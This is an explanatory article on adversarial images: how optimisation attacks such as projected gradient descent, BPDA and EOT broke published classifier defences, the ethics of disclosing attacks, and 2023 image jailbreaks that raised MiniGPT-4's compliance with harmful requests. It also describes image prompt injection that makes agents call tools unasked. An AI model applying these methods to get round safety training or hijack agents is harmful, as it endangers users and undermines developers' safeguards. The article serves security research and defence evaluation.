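# Defending multimodal models against adversarial images: research norms and the risk of publishing attacks

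## How an adversarial image works and what publishing one involves

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixel values have been chosen, usually by an optimisation algorithm, so that an AI model goes wrong when it processes the picture. To a person, it often looks like an ordinary photograph. Researchers first drew attention to such images around 2014 while studying classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. The images caused classifiers to give wrong labels, such as "ostrich" for a series of unrelated photographs. Multimodal models take both images and text as input and answer in text, and some developers now let them operate software, so an adversarial image can also lead to a harmful action.

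Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. That record raises the questions of what evidence would show that a defence works, and how much of a working attack its finders should publish when anyone can download some of the models it works on and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

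### From pixels to text

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder turns pixels into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. A projector converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the answer. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an influential early open model of this kind. They used a single matrix as the projector to connect CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, to the language model Vicuna, and they did not retrain the encoder.

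As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high yields 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. Further layers combine information across patches, and each patch leaves the encoder as one vector, a "visual token". The projector maps these tokens into the language model's word space. The language model then handles them in one sequence with the user's question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*).

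Lee and colleagues joined an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of 50 million, so the part that handles pixels made up roughly 0.06 per cent of the whole. They also looked for where the concept "dog" appears as the model processes a photograph of a dog on grass. They concluded that the encoder and projector produce the concept more or less fully formed, and that the language model mainly translates it into its own vocabulary. If that holds for other models, an attacker who can steer the encoder and projector can largely determine how the language model interprets the picture.

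Developers also reuse encoders. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out that a multimodal model inherits any weaknesses its ready-made encoder had. Some models have no encoder, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of which have a frozen encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none and passes raw image patches through one large matrix. This removes a component that an attacker could study separately, but it keeps the unbroken series of arithmetic steps from pixel to word that the attacks below require.

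### The perturbation budget

Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so the 224 by 224 picture is a list of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any one of them. At ε = 16/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) used this budget on a photograph of a panda. Even with only 33 choices for each value, there are more than 10 to the power of 228,000 permitted pictures.

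Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs a fixed budget for changes to the image. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limit can just replace the picture. With a budget, a researcher can report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still handles correctly when an attacker does the worst that ε allows. They concede that real attackers do not work to such limits, but defend the convention by arguing that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, though passing the narrow test does not guarantee passing a broader one.

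### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a model computed a single score by multiplying each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. Every change then raises the score, and if there are *n* values and their weights have average magnitude *m*, the total increase is ε × *m* × *n*. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents this argument.

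If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *m* is 0.01, a perturbation with ε = 16/255 raises the score by about 94, although the average pixel value contributes only 0.0006. If each value instead moves up or down by the same amount at random, with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically moves by about 0.24, provided the weights are all of similar size. The aimed perturbation therefore moves the score nearly 400 times as far as the random one. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the attacker has a greater advantage with larger images.

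Random noise is a poor test of security because a model that tolerates it can still be fooled by a perturbation people cannot see. When Lee and colleagues added moderate noise to the images in a benchmark of difficult visual questions, or changed their brightness and saturation, they found no clear overall loss of accuracy. Only severe distortion lowered accuracy, by about 21 percentage points with the heaviest noise.

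Real networks are not linear, so the linear explanation fits them imperfectly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the tested networks were less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, although the explanation requires them to be linear along the attack direction. The explanation shows how small changes can accumulate, but it is not a full theory of why deep networks are vulnerable. Attackers don't need such a theory if they can compute which way to change each pixel.

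### Projected gradient descent

The standard way of computing that is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's yardstick. Lightly tidied, their formula is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *xᵗ* the picture after *t* steps, and θ the model's weights. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer *y*. Its gradient, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the loss would grow if each pixel value increased slightly, and the function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate. The attacker moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss. Π then moves any value outside the budget (the set 𝒮 of allowed changes) back to the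 budget's edge, and the attacker repeats the process. To force a particular answer, the attacker measures the loss against that answer instead of *y* and steps in the direction that reduces it.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from tiny pictures (handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs), but the method has carried over to much larger models.

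NVIDIA's tutorial *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on an open multimodal model, using an image of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. After four steps of the attack, the model still scored "stop" above "go", at 13.1 to 11.8. By step eight "go" was ahead, and by step twenty it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The tutorial then repeats the attack with "eject" as the target and gets that answer too, which a classifier with two categories could not have given.

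Images suit this procedure better than text because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. Qi and colleagues estimated that a comparable search over text took about twelve times as much computation.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the image on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and hopes it also works on the target. Researchers disagree about how often it does. Jain and colleagues use the term "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the encoder is public but the language model behind it is secret.

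White-box testing is the usual standard for judging defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that it permits the strongest attacks and therefore measures robustness most accurately. A defence that survives them should also survive weaker attackers, but the reverse does not follow. Research on attacking multimodal models more often assumes black-box access, presumably because the best-known products are closed. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box.

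The white-box standard is based on Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence against adversarial images should therefore work even when the attacker knows its design. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, provided they are easy to replace if they leak and nobody can work them out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each picture would qualify. The weights of a large model are hard to replace, since a company cannot cheaply make new ones.

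A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks to be of "very limited utility". A defence may, for instance, hide the gradient that standard attacks follow (a problem known as obfuscated gradients) without eliminating the adversarial images. An attacker who knows this will look for another way to find them.

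### Three goals

The same optimisation can serve different ends, which differ mainly in who is harmed. An image may cause a false description, as with the traffic light, and harm whoever relies on the answer. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and attaches an image to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone else plants the image, say on a web page, and it acts as a hidden instruction that makes the model act against its user. Jain and colleagues cite work in which an image made a model with access to software tools call them when the user had not asked it to.

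An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the attack's goal. Papers use the term both for how often a model gives a wrong caption and for how often it answers a dangerous request. The goal also changes what the perturbation budget, ε, means. A jailbreaker does not need to hide the alteration, so Qi and colleagues ran their attack both with a budget and without one. NVIDIA notes that when a fully autonomous program processes the screen, there may be no person to notice the change. In such cases ε measures how little change is enough in the laboratory, and an attacker can ignore it.

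Some image attacks involve no optimisation. An attacker can write a legible instruction into the picture, and there is no reason to expect a defence against pixel perturbations to stop it.

### What it means to publish an attack

"Publishing an attack" covers several acts that differ a good deal in what they hand to a stranger.

| Level of release | What a reader gains | What an attacker must still supply |
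|---|---|---|
| Existence of a weakness | Knowledge that an attack is possible | A method, and the skill to find it |
| Method | The principle and the conditions under which it worked | A working program, a model and computing time |
| Code | A program that produces adversarial images | A suitable model and computing time |
| Ready-made images | Files that trigger the behaviour | Access to a vulnerable model |
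| Public demo | A page on which anyone can run the attack | Very little |

A researcher can skip levels, for example by putting up a demo while keeping the code private. The middle rows cover most of what other scientists need to check a result. Mądry and colleagues opened their defence to testing by releasing their code and inviting the public to attack the networks they had trained. Qi and colleagues also released code for their jailbreak, but they redacted most of the toxic output in the paper and discussed possible countermeasures, citing "responsible disclosure".

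How much risk ready-made images add to published code depends on the attack. An image that makes one model misread one traffic light is of little use to anyone else. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make a model comply with many harmful requests that the image had never been optimised for, and people can copy and use such an image without understanding how it works.

Ordinary software security has an established procedure for such decisions, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. In a CERT/CC guide, Householder defines the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating how it is shared among those concerned, and disclosing the flaws and their remedies to parties including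 the public. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal sequence in which the finder reports to the vendor, the vendor confirms the problem and names a date for the patch, and both publish on that day. CERT/CC avoids the phrase "responsible disclosure" because vendors and finders each use it to accuse the other of being irresponsible.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a defender should assume about attackers. A defender can assume the worst whether or not anybody publishes, so the principle does not settle what someone who finds an attack should release. The case for delay rests on the gap between announcing a problem and fixing it. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without a specific way to fix it can give adversaries the advantage until a fix is available.

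Some models may remain vulnerable to an adversarial image indefinitely. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it or filter its inputs, but the publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch. CERT/CC accepts that it may be prudent to withhold some reports until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems, but it reconsiders any such delay once there is evidence that adversaries know of the flaw.

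## The 2018 break of published image defences

In January 2018 the organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, announced that spring's accepted papers, several of which proposed defences against adversarial images. Three days later, according to a WIRED report that March, MIT graduate student Anish Athalye posted a web page claiming to have broken seven of the defences. He had worked with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley.

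*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine accepted papers on defences presented as robust against a white-box attacker, but without mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obscuring the gradient that attacks follow. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading conference.

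### The accuracy that remained

Athalye and colleagues tested each defence on the kind of pictures and against the kind of attacker for which its authors had claimed robustness. Their white-box attacker also knew the design of the defence, including how it generated any random numbers, but not which numbers it would draw for a given picture.

CIFAR-10 contains thumbnail photographs in ten categories, ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The budgets in the table assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255. "RMS" marks budgets that limit the root-mean-square change over the whole picture instead of the change to each pixel value.

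| Defence | Pictures | Budget | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (RMS) | Shattered, stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% (0.1% after a 2020 correction) |
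| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (RMS) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | None found | 16% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | None found | 47% |

Blind guessing among ten categories would score 10 per cent, so the 5 and 9 per cent results count as complete breaks.

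The two defences without obfuscated gradients both use adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial images while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the modest robustness figure claimed for the cascade version or invalidate the claims of Mądry and colleagues. The designers had described their defences accurately, but a network that mislabels more than half of the pictures under attack is not secure.

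### Shattered gradients

Suppose a filter in front of a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels between 0 and 255. All values from 92 to 127 become 109. A very small change to a value of 120 therefore has no effect on the filter's output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in. This makes the classifier look robust, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise that value to 128, which the filter rounds to 146.

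Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is missing or incorrect, whether by design or because of numerical instability. They get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A network computes scores from pixels in a forward pass, then computes the gradient in a backward pass, from scores to pixels. The attacker keeps the real filter in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

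Let *f* be the classifier and *g* a filter whose output closely resembles its input. The simplest substitute for *g* is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. At a picture *x̂* this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants. The right side is the gradient of the undefended classifier at the filtered picture, which the attacker can compute. The approximation is imperfect, but Athalye and colleagues found it good enough when averaged over many steps. Keeping the real filter in the forward pass matters. When they replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

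Against thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used a substitute other than the identity. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, they used the same encoding without its final rounding step. The defence's designers had reported 80 per cent accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA cut this to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against a weaker attack, and it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

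### Stochastic gradients

Other defences add randomness. One of the nine enlarged each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame, which allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. A perturbation fitted to one combination may fail on another, and the gradient for one is a poor guide to the others. The designers tried attacks on small fixed sets of combinations, and the strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

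Expectation over Transformation (EOT) makes it possible by optimising for the average. If *t* is a transformation drawn at random from the defence's distribution *T*, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker draws *n* transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the gradients. Fresh draws at every step gradually cover the distribution, so the attacker doesn't have to enumerate all 12,528 combinations. EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

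### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run the image through a long loop of computation before classifying it. The backward pass then multiplies the gradient by roughly one factor per iteration, which can make it too small or too large to use. Over a hundred iterations, a factor of 0.9 each time would shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and a factor of 1.1 would enlarge it nearly 14,000 times.

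Defense-GAN is built on such a loop. It uses a generator, a network trained to draw digits from a list of numbers *z*. Given a picture, the defence searches for the closest digit the generator can draw and classifies that digit instead. The idea is that the generator cannot draw adversarial pictures, so the search should remove whatever the attacker added.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop by restricting the attacker to pictures that the loop leaves alone. The attacker writes the picture as *x* = *h*(*z*), choosing a differentiable function *h* for which

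$$g(h(z)) = h(z), \quad\text{so that}\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

The right-hand side contains no loop, so the attacker can adjust *z* by ordinary gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues used the generator as *h* and found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was wrong. These digits needed less than one and a half times the distortion that fools an unprotected classifier.

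This attack failed against the software, however, because the software's search is imperfect. The generator could draw the adversarial digits, but the search did not find them and returned different images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time and is the only partial break in the table.

### Breaking the image filters of Guo and colleagues

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the nine defences, a set of filters that clean a picture before it is classified. One filter cuts 30 random squares, each 90 pixels wide, from a picture 224 pixels wide, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions. A second compresses the picture as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100. A third, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from patches five pixels wide, taken from a database of a million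 patches cut from unaltered photographs. Researchers have since tried similar cleaning for multimodal models.

Guo and colleagues tested the filters with a network trained on ordinary pictures. It correctly labelled 40 to 60 per cent of adversarial images with the averaged crops and 30 to 40 per cent with quilting, compared with 76 per cent of untouched pictures. Guo and colleagues expected quilting to be hard to get around because it is random and has no usable derivative.

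They also criticised rival defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle. Yet in their own "gray-box" tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the filter. Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge.

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding shatters the gradient, as in the eight-level example. An attacker using BPDA compresses the current picture, runs the classifier on the compressed version and computes how each pixel of that version affects the loss. The attacker then applies the resulting change to the uncompressed picture, as though compression did nothing, and repeats the process.

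This works because compression at quality 75 leaves a photograph looking much the same, so raising a pixel's value before compression usually raises it afterwards too, once enough small steps have accumulated to cross a rounding threshold. The attacker also runs every new candidate through the real compressor. If compression erases part of the perturbation, the loss does not improve and later steps change the image elsewhere. The perturbation in the final image therefore survives compression.

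To break the cropping defence, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT) instead. A square 90 pixels wide fits into the picture at 18,225 positions, so the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over random crops.

Quilting is still vulnerable, even though none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier. Those pixels determine which clean patches the program selects, and a mosaic of clean patches can be adversarial as a whole. In some experiments, Guo and colleagues had the program pick at random among the ten best matches for each patch, which makes the gradient stochastic as well as shattered. Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques, averaging over random mosaics and using BPDA to approximate the gradient through the selection.

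The attacks reduced accuracy with the strongest filter from over 60 per cent to zero. They did so at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, about 1 per cent of the picture's overall magnitude, and always produced the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

Guo and colleagues suggested privately that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process, and Athalye and colleagues reported the remark in a footnote. The suggestion is reasonable, because a secret patch database could serve as a replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Athalye and colleagues did not test that version of the defence.

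### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues gave other researchers a way to spot obfuscated gradients in their own results. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five signs:

- A single large step along the gradient fools the network more often than many small steps. Small steps should do at least as well, so they have probably become stuck.
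- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, although the attacker knows less.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails sometimes, although the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding's designers had published results showing the second sign but had not acted on them. Adversarial images built on a different network cut their best model's accuracy to 67 per cent, while their white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80 per cent. In 2020, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues) described comparing the two kinds of attack as the typical way to tell real robustness from a hidden gradient.

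Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case. Researchers in several papers nonetheless treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues identified these papers and disproved the inference with a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. Its designers had reported none of the five signs, yet the defence did depend on obfuscated gradients.

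Popovic and colleagues trained such networks on 100 ImageNet categories with a budget of 4/255. Against an ordinary ten-step attack, adding noise to the weights appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9 to 60.6 per cent, but only because the noise interfered with the attack. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, below that of the network without noise.

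Any of the five warning signs is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the absence of all five shows very little. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases.

### Why one break is enough

The counterexample illustrates a more general asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. An attacker has to find only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack within the stated limits succeeds. Ordinary machine-learning practice does not prepare researchers for this, because they usually measure a model on test examples that do not change in response to it.

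In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues argued that researchers should change the purpose of evaluation and try to show that a defence is wrong, while hoping that the attempt fails. They did not blame the defences' failures on laziness. They estimated that most of the papers gave about half their space to evaluation, but that effort went into the wrong kind of test.

Even the way of averaging results can flatter a defence. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the pictures and another attack fools it on the other half. Reported separately, each leaves 50 per cent accuracy. An attacker can try both on every picture, which leaves nothing. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a picture as correctly classified only if it survives every attack tried:

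$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a(x)) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x))$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of attacks, and *f*(*a*(*x*)) is 1 if the classifier labels the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise.

They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, arguing that robustness has not increased if an adversarial image takes ten seconds to generate instead of one. This is right if the question is whether adversarial images exist, but less obviously right for a company deciding what protection to buy. Even so, the time an attack takes tends to fall once somebody publishes a faster method.

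### Releasing the attack code

Athalye and colleagues published working versions of their attacks, together with their own reimplementation of each defence. This is near the far end of a scale that runs from announcing a weakness to offering a public demo. They also published quickly, putting up the web page about three months before the conference, based on the date of April 30, 2018 on Meta's page for *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*.

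Three days would be a worryingly short interval under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, which delay publication to protect users until a fix arrives. These defences had no such users. They were research prototypes tested on standard image datasets, and neither the paper nor the press coverage mentions a product that relied on any of them. WIRED noted that researchers had demonstrated such attacks only in laboratory experiments. The danger, if there was one, was that a developer might adopt one of the defences and trust it, and early publication reduced that danger.

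Deployed classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial images at the time. WIRED gave Google's Cloud Vision service a picture that Athalye had made of two men on skis, and the service labelled it a dog with 91 per cent confidence. A Google spokesperson said the company planned updates to defend against such attacks. The service was vulnerable before the paper appeared, and breaking seven academic defences did not make it more so. The reasoning that excuses quick publication here does not apply to an attack on a model that people already use.

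The researchers whose defences were broken mostly responded calmly. Athalye and colleagues said in their talk slides that they had shown these researchers their results, but did not say when. In their acknowledgements, they thanked researchers from five of the seven broken projects for discussing their defences. Bo Li, a co-author of the paper on local intrinsic dimensionality, told WIRED that the attack pointed to problems "we need to take into account". Zachary Lipton, a co-author of stochastic activation pruning, had not examined the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defence. Yang Song of PixelDefend declined to comment because the work was under review, and Google would not discuss the analysis of its paper.

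Two years later, the released code exposed a mistake by the attackers. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals, keeping strong ones more often than weak ones. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported that the 2018 reimplementation of this defence did not average its answer over many random runs, as the original does. Carlini, who had written the faulty version and accepted sole responsibility for it, had compensated by drawing twice as many signals per layer as the designers prescribed.

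The published attack failed against the correct version of the defence, forcing the chosen wrong label in fewer than half of the attempts even after 10,000 steps. Images built on the same network without the defence succeeded more often, in 70 per cent of attempts, which is one of the warning signs. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent.

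The conclusion that the defence failed was correct, but for two years the published evidence for it was wrong. Carlini and Dhillon, the defence's lead author, agree that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code. This is the best argument for releasing attack code in this kind of research, since attackers also make mistakes, and a defence's designers can correct those mistakes only if they can run the attack.

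### The 2019 guide and the thirteen defences of 2020

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and others turned the lessons of the break into general advice. Mądry, whose defence had held, was a co-author. Besides a fixed budget and adaptive attacks, the guide recommends plotting accuracy against the size of the perturbation, which is an easy way to check the attack. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as the allowed perturbation grows. If the curve levels off above that, the attack has probably become stuck.

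Designers took the main point to heart. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and got past every one. (A 2025 test of twelve defences for language models went much the same way.)

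One of the thirteen, *k*-Winners-Take-All, was a deliberate challenge to the 2018 findings. It keeps only the *k* largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which signals are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless, as the designers intended. They argued that this was enough protection and supported the claim with black-box attacks that transferred images from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transfers are often weak because networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly inside.

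The attack targeted the network directly, estimating its overall slope from 20,000 random points around each picture. The designers had claimed 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version with adversarial training, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but the attack reduced this to 0.16 per cent. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defence had made the network much weaker.

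In another case the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack, but the attack had the wrong aim. Their detector adds random noise to a picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores shift too much. The designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of adversarial images and that EOT had not helped the attacker much. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks make the classifier unnaturally confident in the wrong label, which the detector picks up. They instead adjusted the adversarial image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The detector then caught 17 per cent of the images, and none when they added EOT.

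Tramèr and colleagues beat the thirteen defences with techniques already in the literature, and they attribute the problem to method. Many designers had reused an "adaptive" attack that worked on an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated.

Tramèr and colleagues were also more explicit about their conduct. Before submitting their paper, they wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial images to check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack. All thirteen teams had also published their own code or supplied it on request, whereas only four of the defences in the 2018 study had complete public code when Athalye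 and colleagues wrote.

### Objections to break papers

Papers written solely to break someone else's defence have become a genre. Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability)* (2019) reduced a detector's success to zero with an attack that was not designed to evade the detector, and thanked the detector's designers for releasing the code that made the test possible. The *'adversarial examples' directory* on gwern.net lists a 2024 paper by Carlini that, according to its title, breaks a defence named Sabre by fixing one line of code.

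One complaint is that the attackers choose the target. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended their work on local intrinsic dimensionality only as a way of studying adversarial images, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues recorded this and attacked it anyway. They had some justification, since Ma and colleagues had argued that the method was hard to evade and had tried an adaptive attack of their own. Still, "broken" is a harsh word for a measuring tool, and a reader who sees only the table would not know that the method was not intended as a defence.

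Another complaint is that attackers defeat the parts of a defence separately when its designers meant them to work together. Athalye and colleagues accept this description, but reply that stacking weak defences rarely produces a strong one unless we have reason to think each covers the others' gaps. They add that some combinations with adversarial training do worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding supports their argument, but the argument remains a presumption for any combination that nobody has attacked as a whole.

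Tramèr and colleagues argue that papers that break defences, including some of their own, usually present the one attack that worked and omit the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it. Other researchers then copy the attack as if it were a standard test, which may be part of why so many adaptive evaluations were poor. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues therefore walks through each case from the first reading onwards and includes the ideas that failed.

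They also decline to conclude that the underlying techniques are worthless, since a different version of one might add some robustness. They chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported all of them regardless of the outcome. This means they did not select only defences that were easy to break, but the sample was not random, so it does not give a failure rate for defences in general. The results do show that acceptance at a leading conference, with an adaptive attack in the paper, was not good evidence that a defence worked.

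## The 2023 image attacks on open models

The defences that failed between 2018 and 2020 protected classifiers, whose worst error is a wrong label. In 2023, three teams used the same kind of optimisation to attack open multimodal models that normally refuse harmful requests. Developers call a model trained to behave this way "aligned". They usually train it through instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer.

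Qi and colleagues posted their paper in June 2023. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues followed on 26 June with *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), and Bailey, Ong and colleagues released the first version of *Image Hijacks* (2024) in September 2023. When the first two teams ran their attacks, the public could not yet use the image features of GPT-4 and Gemini, so both teams used open models of similar design.

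### One picture and 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues began with 66 derogatory sentences: 21 about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity as a whole. An early language model without safety training had written them. The attack looks for a picture that makes the target model as likely as possible to write these sentences:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{x \in \mathcal{B}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

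Here *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes sentence *yᵢ* after processing picture *x*, and ℬ is the set of permitted pictures. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the sentence adds about 46 to the sum. If each has a probability of 0.5, it adds about 14. The optimisation uses only the picture and the sentences, without any harmful requests.

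Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent on a single data-centre graphics processor. They paired the resulting image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged by hand whether the model had complied. The table gives the compliance rates for their main target, MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the language model Vicuna.

| Input alongside the instruction | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
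|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
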